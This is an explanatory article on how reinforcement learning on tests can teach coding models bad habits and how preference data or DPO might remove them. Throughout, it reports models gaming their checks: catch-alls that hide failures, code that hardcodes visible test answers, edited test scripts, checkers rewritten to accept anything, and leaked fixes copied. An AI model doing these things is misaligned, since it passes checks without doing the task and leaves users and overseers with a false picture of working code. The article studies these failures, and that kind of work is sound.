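# Coding habits learned from reward: can preference data or redesigned training environments remove them?

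## What reward-driven coding habits are

A reward-driven coding habit is a way of writing code that a language model learns because it raises the model's score during training, even though users do not want it. For example, the model may wrap every operation in error handling that hides failures, return a made-up number when a lookup fails, write code that works only for the inputs in the tests, or change the tests themselves. Reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task, is the extreme case.

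Many of these models work as coding agents. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a setup in which a program called the harness gives the model a task, then runs the model's commands and returns the results until the model replies without a command. The harness contains nothing learned, so when two models behave differently in the same harness, the difference comes from their training.

### How developers train a coding model

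Laboratories train language models in stages. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed three that all laboratories used at the start of that year: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A fourth, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, was added during the year. Alibaba's Qwen team used a similar sequence to train the coding model described in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026).

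In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents and code. The Qwen team then ran a second round for programming, using source code in 370 programming languages and about 600 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of whole software projects. At this point, the model can continue a file plausibly but has had little practice following instructions.

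In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce examples of good work. The Qwen team's examples included step-by-step records of agents completing programming tasks, and the team ran the code to check that the work succeeded. Another agent acted as a user and tried out the proposed code and commands, so the team could discard answers that did not work.

The next kind of training uses preference data, which are records of people choosing between two outputs or saying whether they approve of one. In the classic method, developers use these data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like an output, and then train the main model to score well with it. Developers often use a model instead of people to make the judgements. The Qwen team sampled several answers to each request and had a judging model compare every possible pair on a checklist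 that included accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. The team then fine-tuned on the ranked answers. It reported a more consistent style, clearer language and more initiative towards the user, which concern the conversation more than the code.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) on tests. In RL, the model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A grader scores each rollout, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a test suite, another program, a model or a person. A score that a program computes is called a verifiable reward. For code, the program usually runs a set of tests and checks whether they pass. The training environment consists of the task, files, tools, tests and scoring rule.

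Developers can build such environments in bulk from public software projects. They find a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that fixed a reported bug, and separate it into the project before the fix, the fix, and the accompanying tests. The Qwen team accepted an environment only if its checking script could distinguish the buggy version from the fixed one by running both. The team also planted bugs in working projects, and this method alone produced about 800,000 tasks. During training, the model receives the buggy project and a description of the problem, edits the files, and earns the reward if the tests then pass. The method is practical at this scale because nobody has to read the code.

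RL on tests also made models more skilled. Karpathy, in a review quoted on the blog of software developer Simon Willison (2025), credits this stage with teaching models to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they solve it. Dropping the stage to get rid of its side effects would therefore also lose some of these gains.

### A price that becomes zero

The function below shows the best-known habit. It adapts an example from *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

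```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        row = db.query("SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
        return row[0]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

An online shop calls this function to look up an item's price. If the lookup fails, Python raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program and passes up through the calling code until some code handles it. Here the `except` line catches almost any exception, and the function returns 0.

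Suppose the model got the table name wrong and wrote `items` instead of `products`. Without the error handling, the first test that opens a product page would crash and fail. The error handling lets the page load with a price of 0, so any test that checks only whether the page loads will pass. A test that compares the price with the correct figure would catch the mistake, but if the suite has no such test, the faulty function gets a full score.

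A customer can now get the item for free. This can happen even when the table name is right, because a briefly dropped database connection has the same effect. The function returns 0 for both a free item and a failed lookup, so the code that called it cannot distinguish them. Testers may also miss the bug, leaving customers to find it first. If the model had left out the `try` and `except` lines, the page would have failed with a message about a missing table, which a programmer could trace and fix.

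Catching errors is sometimes the right choice. For example, a program that copies files from a failing disk should record an unreadable file and continue with the next one. The problem with `get_price` is that it returns a made-up value and hides the failure from the code that could have handled it.

### Three kinds of habit

Some habits produce code that works but is worse than it should be. With the correct table name, `get_price` is an example, because it returns the right price nearly all the time and hides the remaining failures. The LessWrong post lists similar habits, such as checking whether an object has a field that it always has, or supplying a default for a dictionary entry that should never be missing. Bloat is another form. Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, trains its own coding model with RL, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two habits that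 appeared during that training. The model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor's account is some evidence of what training does because its researchers watched the model while it trained, whereas users see only the finished product.

Other habits fit the code to the tests. If a visible test asks for the price of item 7 and expects 19.99, a model can pass it with a line that returns 19.99 whenever the item number is 7. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, lets agents do this. Each agent works in a folder that holds a problem statement, an unfinished solution, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent can write the expected answers into its solution, or have the solution read them from the test file while it runs. The benchmark holds back a random 30% of the original test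 cases, up to ten, without telling the agent that they exist. Code that relies on the visible answers should do badly on these hidden cases.

The remaining habits are forms of cheating. The agent edits the test script so that everything passes, makes the program exit early with a success code, or copies the fix that the project's own programmers wrote. Copying is possible because the tasks come from real projects whose later history is public, and a carelessly prepared environment may still contain that history. The Qwen team saw agents fetch known fixes during RL even after it had removed the obvious leaks. Gui gave several current models hard tasks from three large projects, with the network blocked and the later history deleted, and nearly every model still looked for the answer. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in leaky training environments. That is a reasonable inference,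 but the study tested finished models and did not observe their training.

Researchers often use "reward hacking" for both special-casing and cheating, and Gui's list of known hacks includes both. The Qwen team counted them separately in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), where an automated review labelled suspicious behaviour in rollouts of the team's Qwen-Turbo model on its training tasks.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Passed the final tests |
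|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 59.99% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

Fitting code to the visible tests was far more common than tampering with them. In the last column, only the rollouts that retrieved a solution passed more often than the baseline. The other two behaviours may still improve the chance of passing, because models may turn to them mainly on hard tasks, where any attempt is likely to fail. Gui found such a pattern for attempts to recover the known fix, which were rare on easy problems. The figures come from one model in one company's environments, and the review looked for behaviour that could lead to hacking, so a labelled rollout is not necessarily a successful cheat.

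Different kinds of habits may need different fixes. No user wants an agent to delete the tests in any project, so developers can write one rule against it, and a program can often enforce that rule, for instance by restoring the original test files before scoring. Special-casing is not a matter of taste either, but detecting it takes test cases the model has not seen. Needless error handling is harder to define. The same `try` block may be a fault in a shop's checkout and good practice in a backup script, so a penalty on every `try` block would also punish good uses. Someone who knows what the code is for has to judge, which is the argument for asking people.

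These boundaries are not sharp. Gui counts looking through a project's full history as honest work when the agent uses a routine command, because engineers do this every day, but as hacking when the agent is looking for the later fix, so some cases of cheating also require judgement. An invented default can also be hard to classify. If a model returns 0 because 0 happens to satisfy a visible test, it has fitted its code to that test.

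The Qwen team argues that tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but check only a small part of what the user intended. Human expert review captures that intent much better, but no laboratory can afford it for every rollout. Model judges are cheap and can take the user's intent into account, but a model trained against them for long enough may learn to exploit their mistakes.

### The complaints that made the habit known

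Needless error handling became a popular complaint in the autumn of 2025. On 9 October, Karpathy (2025) wrote on X that he did not know what laboratories were doing to models during RL, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He jokingly asked people to sign a "welfare petition" for better rewards in cases of exceptions. The post had nearly 6,900 likes in a saved copy of the thread. In a follow-up, he posted an absurdly cautious function for dividing one number by another. One programmer replied that the recent major models would even insert fake values so that a function could never fail. Another knew people who considered such caution a feature.

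Karpathy gave more detail the same month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small chatbot, and had found coding agents of little use for it. He called them "way too over-defensive" and complained that they kept adding `try` blocks and bloating the code. He thought they treated the project as production software, which has to survive unexpected conditions, while his code relied on assumptions he knew were safe. This supports the view that the habit is partly a matter of taste, since a team that maintains a payment system might have asked for some of the same checks.

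The LessWrong post offers a diagnosis and a stopgap. Its writer blames RL that trains models to avoid easily detectable failures, such as crashes and failed unit tests, and expects the behaviour to continue until training environments get much better. Meanwhile the writer gives coding agents standing instructions:

- fail early and visibly when a key assumption turns out to be false
- pass errors up to the calling code instead of logging a warning and carrying on
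- assume that data which should always exist does exist
- never return an invalid default after an error

A commenter adds a second pass, in which the model reviews its changes and replaces any placeholder value with a descriptive error. The commenter does this because, in their view, a model often cannot follow every instruction in one go but can identify the lapse afterwards. Both remedies change the prompt and not the model, so every user has to apply them again.

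All of this evidence comes from practitioners' observations. Neither Karpathy nor the LessWrong writer counted how often the habit appears or compared a model before and after RL. The habit could have other sources, including the many beginners' programs and tutorials in the pretraining text that catch errors too freely. To determine whether RL causes it, a researcher would need to measure the habit rate (the share of outputs on a stated set of tasks that show the habit) at each stage of training.

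If RL on tests does produce or strengthen these habits, a developer could try to remove them in two ways. The first is to train on targeted preference data, which consists of human judgements on pairs of outputs chosen because only one shows the habit. How many such judgements would it take to discourage a model from writing functions like `get_price`? The second is to redesign the training environments, without using human judgements. Can developers change the tasks, tests and scoring so that returning 0 lowers the model's reward?

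## How a test-based reward teaches a habit

RL on tests can teach a model to hide errors even though no developer intends to reward that behavior. The arithmetic of a single training update shows how hiding errors can become a habit if it makes code slightly more likely to pass the tests.

### One training update

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. For a coding task such as `get_price`, one update has four steps:

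1. The model writes several solutions to the same task, for example eight versions of `get_price`. These rollouts form a group.
2. The grader runs the tests on each version and gives it 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. This gives the rollout's advantage.
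4. The program adjusts the model so that text from rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more probable and text from rollouts with a negative advantage becomes less probable.

For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If four of the eight versions pass, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing version gets an advantage of +1 and each failing version gets −1. If only one version passes, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from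 the group.

GRPO also limits how much the model can change. It computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and gives no credit for further change once that ratio leaves a narrow band. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually the model before RL.

The formula measures nothing about the quality of the code beyond the test result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong solutions.

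### From a three-point edge to a habit

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that plain code passes the tests 50% of the time. Code with a catch-all, meaning a handler that catches every exception and returns a default, passes 53% of the time, because it sometimes turns a crash into a 0 that no test checks. Half of the rollouts use the catch-all. The mean reward is then 0.515 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so in a large group the average advantages are:

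- with the catch-all: (0.53 − 0.515) / 0.5 = +0.03
- without it: (0.50 − 0.515) / 0.5 = −0.03

A single rollout gets an advantage of about +1 or −1, so a researcher reading through one batch of rollouts would not notice a difference this small. In a group of 64 rollouts, with 32 of each kind, an average of 17 catch-all versions and 16 plain versions would pass. The catch-all versions would pass more often in about 55% of such groups, and the plain versions in about 36%.

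Over 1,000 such groups, code with the catch-all would pass about 960 more times than plain code, while chance would typically shift that difference by only about 126. The reward therefore favors the catch-all slightly but consistently. If each update raised the odds of using the catch-all by a tenth of one percent, its share would grow from 50% to 73% after 1,000 updates and to 95% after 3,000.

The same difference in pass rate produces larger average advantages on hard tasks. If plain code passes 2% of the time and code with the catch-all passes 5% of the time, their average advantages are about −0.08 and +0.08.

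For this to happen, the catch-all must sometimes let a faulty attempt pass the tests, and the tests must miss the harm it does. There is some evidence for the second condition. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents and found that error-handling code was the least tested kind, with tests missing as much as 81.0% of it in Python and 86.0% in Java. If no test runs a handler, it can return anything without lowering the reward. The study covered finished pull requests, not training tasks, but developers build many training tasks from similar projects.

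It also matters that the tests make the same mistake every time. No way of writing code can exploit random grading errors, and they mostly slow learning down. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.85% with correct rewards. A test suite with no price check, by contrast, rewards the same handler on every attempt.

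Even so, a behavior that earns slightly more reward may never become a habit. The same review describes experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted loopholes in the grader of an arithmetic task. When the grader wrongly rewarded the word "python", the model's real success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A loophole that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little by using it. The damage depended on how much reward a trigger added, multiplied by how often the model already produced it. The catch-all in the example is common but adds very little reward, so other pressures might outweigh it in a real run. Similarly, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that the amount of wrong code rewarded by a leaky test suite stayed flat during training.

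### What a passing rollout carries along

The test result is one number for the whole rollout, and *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in an output the same advantage. If a version of `get_price` passes because its query is right, training also raises the probability of its variable names, comments and error handling. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy described this as "sucking supervision through a straw". He said that a model may follow several wrong paths before it reaches the answer, and that training then encourages all of them.

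Part of this noise cancels out over many rollouts, because a line with no effect on the result also appears in similar attempts that fail, where training lowers its probability. The line can still become more common if it tends to appear alongside something that does help.

In another invented example, half of a model's attempts are careful and pass 65% of the time, while the other half are careless and pass 35% of the time. The model adds a catch-all to 60% of the careful attempts and 40% of the careless ones. The catch-all never affects a test, but code with it still passes 53% of the time, against 47% for code without it. As training replaces careless attempts with careful ones, the share of code with a catch-all rises from 50% towards 60%.

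The two examples need different fixes. When the catch-all helps code pass by hiding mistakes, a test that exposes those mistakes removes that advantage. But better tests may not remove a catch-all that merely appears alongside careful work and is harmless in every test, so a developer would have to discourage it directly.

### How cheating emerged in Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed a habit from its first appearance. They studied cheating rather than error handling because they could measure cheating exactly.

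The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a few numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model gets one file with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and another with the code that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both. The training reward depends on whether the answer passes the returned version of the checking code, and on a small format requirement. The researchers also tested each answer against the original puzzle, but did not use the result in training. They counted a rollout as hacking if it passed the returned check but did not solve the original puzzle.

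They first applied GRPO directly to eight open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. RL alone taught two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to hack. The other six improved at the puzzle instead.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning on those six models before RL. They started with about 16,000 solutions by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned check. When o4-mini could not find an answer, it occasionally rewrote the check, and those solutions passed too. About 1.2% of the examples they kept, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

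After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to hack, and their hacking rates peaked at 80–90%. They also solved fewer puzzles honestly, so cheating replaced a skill they already had. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning but stayed near zero, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

A control run shows that the hacks in the fine-tuning data contributed to hacking during RL. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the same RL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. They also tried remedies during RL, including a changed training prompt.

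In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Larger shares led to earlier hacking. With 5%, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while with the larger shares both reached between 45% and 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% whatever the share.

The models also cheated in different ways, so the form a habit takes can be a clue to how the model learned it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the check to accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned by RL alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

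The tendency carried over to ordinary programming problems. The researchers tested three models on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after RL on the puzzle. They showed each model up to three test cases, and another model judged whether the solutions that passed these had copied the expected answers. From before fine-tuning to after RL, the rate of copying rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after RL. The judging model agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increases are large.

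The set-up made cheating easy. The prompt told the model that it would get a reward only if the test passed, and asked it to return the test file. The models were also small by current standards. The experiment shows how a habit can start and spread, but its rates do not predict how often a commercial coding agent would show the same habit.

### Other possible origins

Karpathy blamed RL for needless error handling, and the arithmetic of GRPO makes that plausible. At least three other explanations fit the same complaint.

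**Human-written code.** Models may have picked up the habit in pretraining. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large comparison, lists improper exception handling as a typical weakness of human code, although "improper" could mean too little error handling as well as too much. Karpathy gave a similar explanation in the interview with Patel, where he said that the agents misread his project because they had "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things" on the internet. If most code that resembles a task comes from production systems, a model will add production-style checks even without being rewarded for them.

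Evidence from older models points the same way. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B all tended to raise generic exceptions where specific ones would have been more informative. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 date from 2024, before what Karpathy describes as the point when RL on tests became a standard training stage. But raising a vague exception is a different fault from catching every exception, so this finding shows only that poor error handling is not limited to models trained with the newest methods.

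**Imitation of another model.** Fine-tuning examples often come from another model. A solution with a needless catch-all still works, so running the examples to check them doesn't filter it out. Countdown-Code showed that a model can learn to cheat this way, and a catch-all should get through even more easily because it looks like normal code.

People who compare two answers may prefer cautious code that appears to handle every problem, especially if they do not run it. A model judge could have the same bias. No one has directly measured this for error handling, but if raters caused the habit, more ordinary preference data would make it worse.

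These explanations can all be true at once. Pretraining could supply the catch-all, fine-tuning could make it common enough to appear in most groups of rollouts, and RL could then favour it.

### Comparing a model before and after RL

A researcher could separate the explanations by comparing how often the habit appears in checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of training. An increase after a particular stage would suggest a cause, which the researcher could test by repeating that stage with only the suspected cause changed.

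| Explanation | When the habit rate should rise | What to change in a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written code | During pretraining | Remove code with needless catch-alls from the pretraining text |
| Imitation of another model | During fine-tuning, or later in RL | Remove examples with needless catch-alls |
| Raters who like cautious code | During training on preference data | Remove pairs in which only one answer has a needless catch-all |
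| Reward from tests | During RL on tests | Replace the test results with random rewards |

The second run is necessary because comparing checkpoints alone can suggest the wrong cause. In Countdown-Code, hacking was almost absent after fine-tuning and rose sharply during RL, so anyone comparing the model only before and after RL would have concluded that RL was the source. Only the run with clean examples showed that, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the habit came from the fine-tuning data.

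A model's style may change during RL for reasons unrelated to the tests, so training with random rewards serves as a control. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) used this control to study another habit, writing code while reasoning about logic puzzles. Training with correct rewards made Qwen2.5-7B do this less often. Random rewards and rewards for format alone had no significant effect, which suggests that the correct rewards caused the change. If catch-alls became more common with test rewards but not with random ones, the evidence that the tests cause them would be much stronger.

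The closest published comparison for error handling is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 model, mainly to test whether its behaviour came to depend more on what it believed about its grader, and found that it did. As a side check, they measured how often each checkpoint used `try` and `except` on short Python tasks, rather than code that stops at once when a condition fails. They describe all four rates as "similarly close to the edge" of the scale, with none at 0% or 100%. These rates give no sign that the habit grew much between the early and late checkpoints.

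This result does not rule out RL as a cause. Even the earliest of the four checkpoints had already been through some RL, so the comparison would not reveal a habit that formed at the start of RL. Højmark and colleagues also defined the cautious style as catching specific exceptions and returning a fallback value, which is often good practice, whereas Karpathy complained about handlers for cases that would almost never occur. No published study appears to have counted catch-all handlers in the same model's code before and after RL on tests.

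## How targeted preference data changes a coding model

A developer can train a model on targeted preference data to remove needless catch-alls without knowing which training stage produced them.

### Building a pair

A targeted pair holds two solutions to one task. Both pass the tests, but only one shows the habit. For the online shop, a reviewer might prefer this version, which uses the correct table name:

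```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    row = db.query("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", item_id)
    return row[0]
```

The rejected version differs only in the catch-all:

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        row = db.query("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", item_id)
        return row[0]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the rejected version also had the wrong table name and failed the tests, the model could keep the catch-all and learn only to avoid wrong table names, which the test reward already trains it to do.

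The two solutions should match in other ways too. If most of the rejected solutions contain long comments and most of the preferred ones do not, the model could satisfy nearly every comparison by writing shorter comments, and it might go on writing catch-alls without comments. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe this as a credit assignment problem in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. A preference label records which output is better but not why, so each irrelevant difference is another possible reason for the preference.

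The two versions cannot match perfectly here, because the catch-all adds three lines and the preferred version is always shorter. A developer can offset this by adding pairs in which the better version is longer, for example because it catches a lost database connection and raises a clearer error. Ties can also help. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes taking two answers to one question, placing them under an unrelated question and labelling them equal. A reward model can learn from such pairs not to reward features like bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

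The data should also include tasks like the backup script, where the reviewer prefers the version that catches the error. Without these tasks, the model could learn never to catch errors.

### Where the pairs come from

The simplest way to collect preference data is to have the model write two solutions and a programmer pick one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the usual way to collect data for a reward model. The data is on-policy, meaning it comes from the current version of the model, so the rejected code is code the model really writes. But two attempts usually differ in names, structure and comments as well, and they may both have the habit or both lack it. If half of the model's outputs contain a catch-all, exactly one solution will have it in about half of random pairs. If only 5% do, that falls to about one pair in ten. A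 program can search for suitable pairs before anyone reads them.

Human edits give a closer match because a programmer removes the catch-all from the model's own solution and leaves the rest alone. Editing takes longer than choosing between two solutions, but it also shows exactly where the fault was. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that Meta used human revisions for its Llama 3.1 models, though apparently to widen the difference in quality rather than to isolate one change.

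A second model can make such edits more cheaply, with people checking the results. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested machine edits, without the human check, on 32,000 general requests. They had GPT-4-turbo lightly revise answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used each revision as the preferred answer. In a comparison set, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch. The two answers in each pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average in the revised set, but only 24% in the comparison set. Training on the revised pairs gave the best results of the four datasets, which is good evidence that closely matched pairs help. However, the revisions aimed to improve clarity, correctness and engagement all at once, so the experiment did not isolate a single habit.

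The human check matters because models make mistakes when they rewrite code. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for pairs of insecure and secure programs. Security analysis tools found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure versions. One round of corrections reduced this to 12.7%, and three rounds reduced it to 9.4% but made the code overengineered. For `get_price`, a program can confirm that the edited version passes the tests and changes only a few lines, but a programmer still has to judge whether the handler was needed.

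A developer could also have the rewriting model add catch-alls to clean code. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes both improving the losing answer and deliberately making the winning one worse. However, the added catch-alls might not resemble those that the main model writes.

### Training through a reward model

A developer can use the preference pairs to train a reward model to score the preferred solution in each pair higher than the rejected one. During RL, the reward model scores new solutions, and those scores serve as the reward.

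The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a task x and two solutions y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it gives the probability that a person prefers y₁:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. If reviewers prefer the plain `get_price` nine times out of ten, the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. To fit the reward model, the training program minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where y_w is the preferred solution and y_l the rejected one:

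$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

During RL, the main model π tries to earn a high reward but, as in GRPO, pays a penalty for drifting from a reference copy π_ref:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the model drifts from the original, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, which multiplies each output's old probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

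Suppose the catch-all version scores 2.2 less than the plain one on every task, and the model writes only these two versions. The formula predicts that with β = 1, the odds of a catch-all fall by a factor of nine, so a habit rate of 50% drops to 10%. With β = 0.5, the odds fall by a factor of 81, and the rate drops to about 1%. A habit that starts at 90% would fall only to 50% with β = 1, and to 10% with β = 0.5. These figures assume ideal conditions. Real training does not reach the exact solution, and the reward difference varies between tasks.

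The method fails when the reward model misjudges new code. If it has learned to penalize the word `except`, the main model could write `if row is None: return 0`, which hides a missing item without using that word. The code would pass the tests and avoid the penalty, so RL could make it more common. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL term keeps the main model close to outputs on which the reward model is accurate. A lower β therefore suppresses the habit more strongly but also makes the reward model's mistakes easier to exploit.

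### Training directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by turning the exact solution around, so that the reward is written in terms of the main model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the task, so it is the same for both solutions in a pair and cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves the DPO loss, again averaged over all pairs:

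$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

For each pair, the training program computes the probability of both solutions under the current model and the frozen reference copy. It then adjusts the current model to widen the gap in favour of the preferred solution. The adjustment is larger the worse the model ranks the pair. It starts at half its maximum size and shrinks as the gap grows.

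A small β makes this push last longer. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the adjustment shrinks to a tenth of its maximum only after the odds of the preferred solution against the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a whole program is the product of many token probabilities. Even so, DPO can keep changing a model that has almost stopped writing the rejected version.

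DPO and RL with a reward model lead to the same result in theory, but DPO trains only on the solutions in the preference pairs, while RL also scores new ones as the model writes them. If `except Exception: return 0` is the only way of making up a price that the pairs show, DPO gives the model no direct signal about other ways.

### When both solutions become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how likely the preferred solution is relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* with a model that gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. If training changes these probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, the loss is zero even though the preferred answer has become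 less likely.

Suppose these answers are the plain `get_price`, the version that returns 0, and a version that returns −1 when the lookup fails. The model no longer writes the catch-all from the training pair, but it now writes code that returns a made-up price in 80% of its answers, up from 70%.

The same thing happens in real models. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses fell on test data after DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests,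 its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single preference pair made the preferred response more likely, but that updates from many pairs interfered with each other. A brief check may miss this interference, so developers should track the probability of the preferred solutions throughout training.

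Razin and colleagues traced displacement to pairs whose two outputs have similar internal representations in the model. Closely matched pairs identify the habit most clearly, but they can also do the most damage to the code the developer wants to keep. In the refusal experiment, removing the most similar pairs prevented the damage and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss. The same filter might discard the pairs that best isolate a coding habit.

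The `get_price` pair shows how DPO can make correct code less likely. A language model computes each token's probability from the text before it. Both versions open with the same line, so that line's contribution to the loss cancels. After `try:`, the preceding text differs, so the contributions no longer cancel. DPO therefore lowers the probability of the correct query line inside the `try` block along with that of `return 0`.

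DPO also works poorly when the pairs do not resemble what the model writes. If the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred outputs to reduce the mismatch. Even then, the preferred outputs may be worse than the model's own. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training that model to prefer such answers could make it worse.

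Pairs can go out of date for the same reason. Suppose an early version of the model writes `except Exception: return 0` and a later one writes `prices.get(item_id, 0)`, which also returns 0 for a missing item. Pairs that penalise the old form have little effect on the later version, which rarely writes it, so the developer needs new pairs.

### Imitation and DPO on code

A developer who has a clean version of each solution could instead fine-tune the model on those versions alone. Yin and colleagues compared this approach with DPO for six properties of code. They gathered 120,833 correct solutions, written by people and by three models, to programming problems from APPS, a public collection. They used tests and analysis tools, not human reviewers, to pick the better solution in each pair. They then trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 500 other problems.

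The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Property | Training pairs | Before | Imitation | DPO | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3,868 | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Security | 3,145 | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
| No code smells | 9,077 | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Efficiency | 3,358 | 80.8% | 84.5% | 78.0% | 85.9% |
| Simplicity | 3,392 | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
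| Conciseness | 3,349 | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

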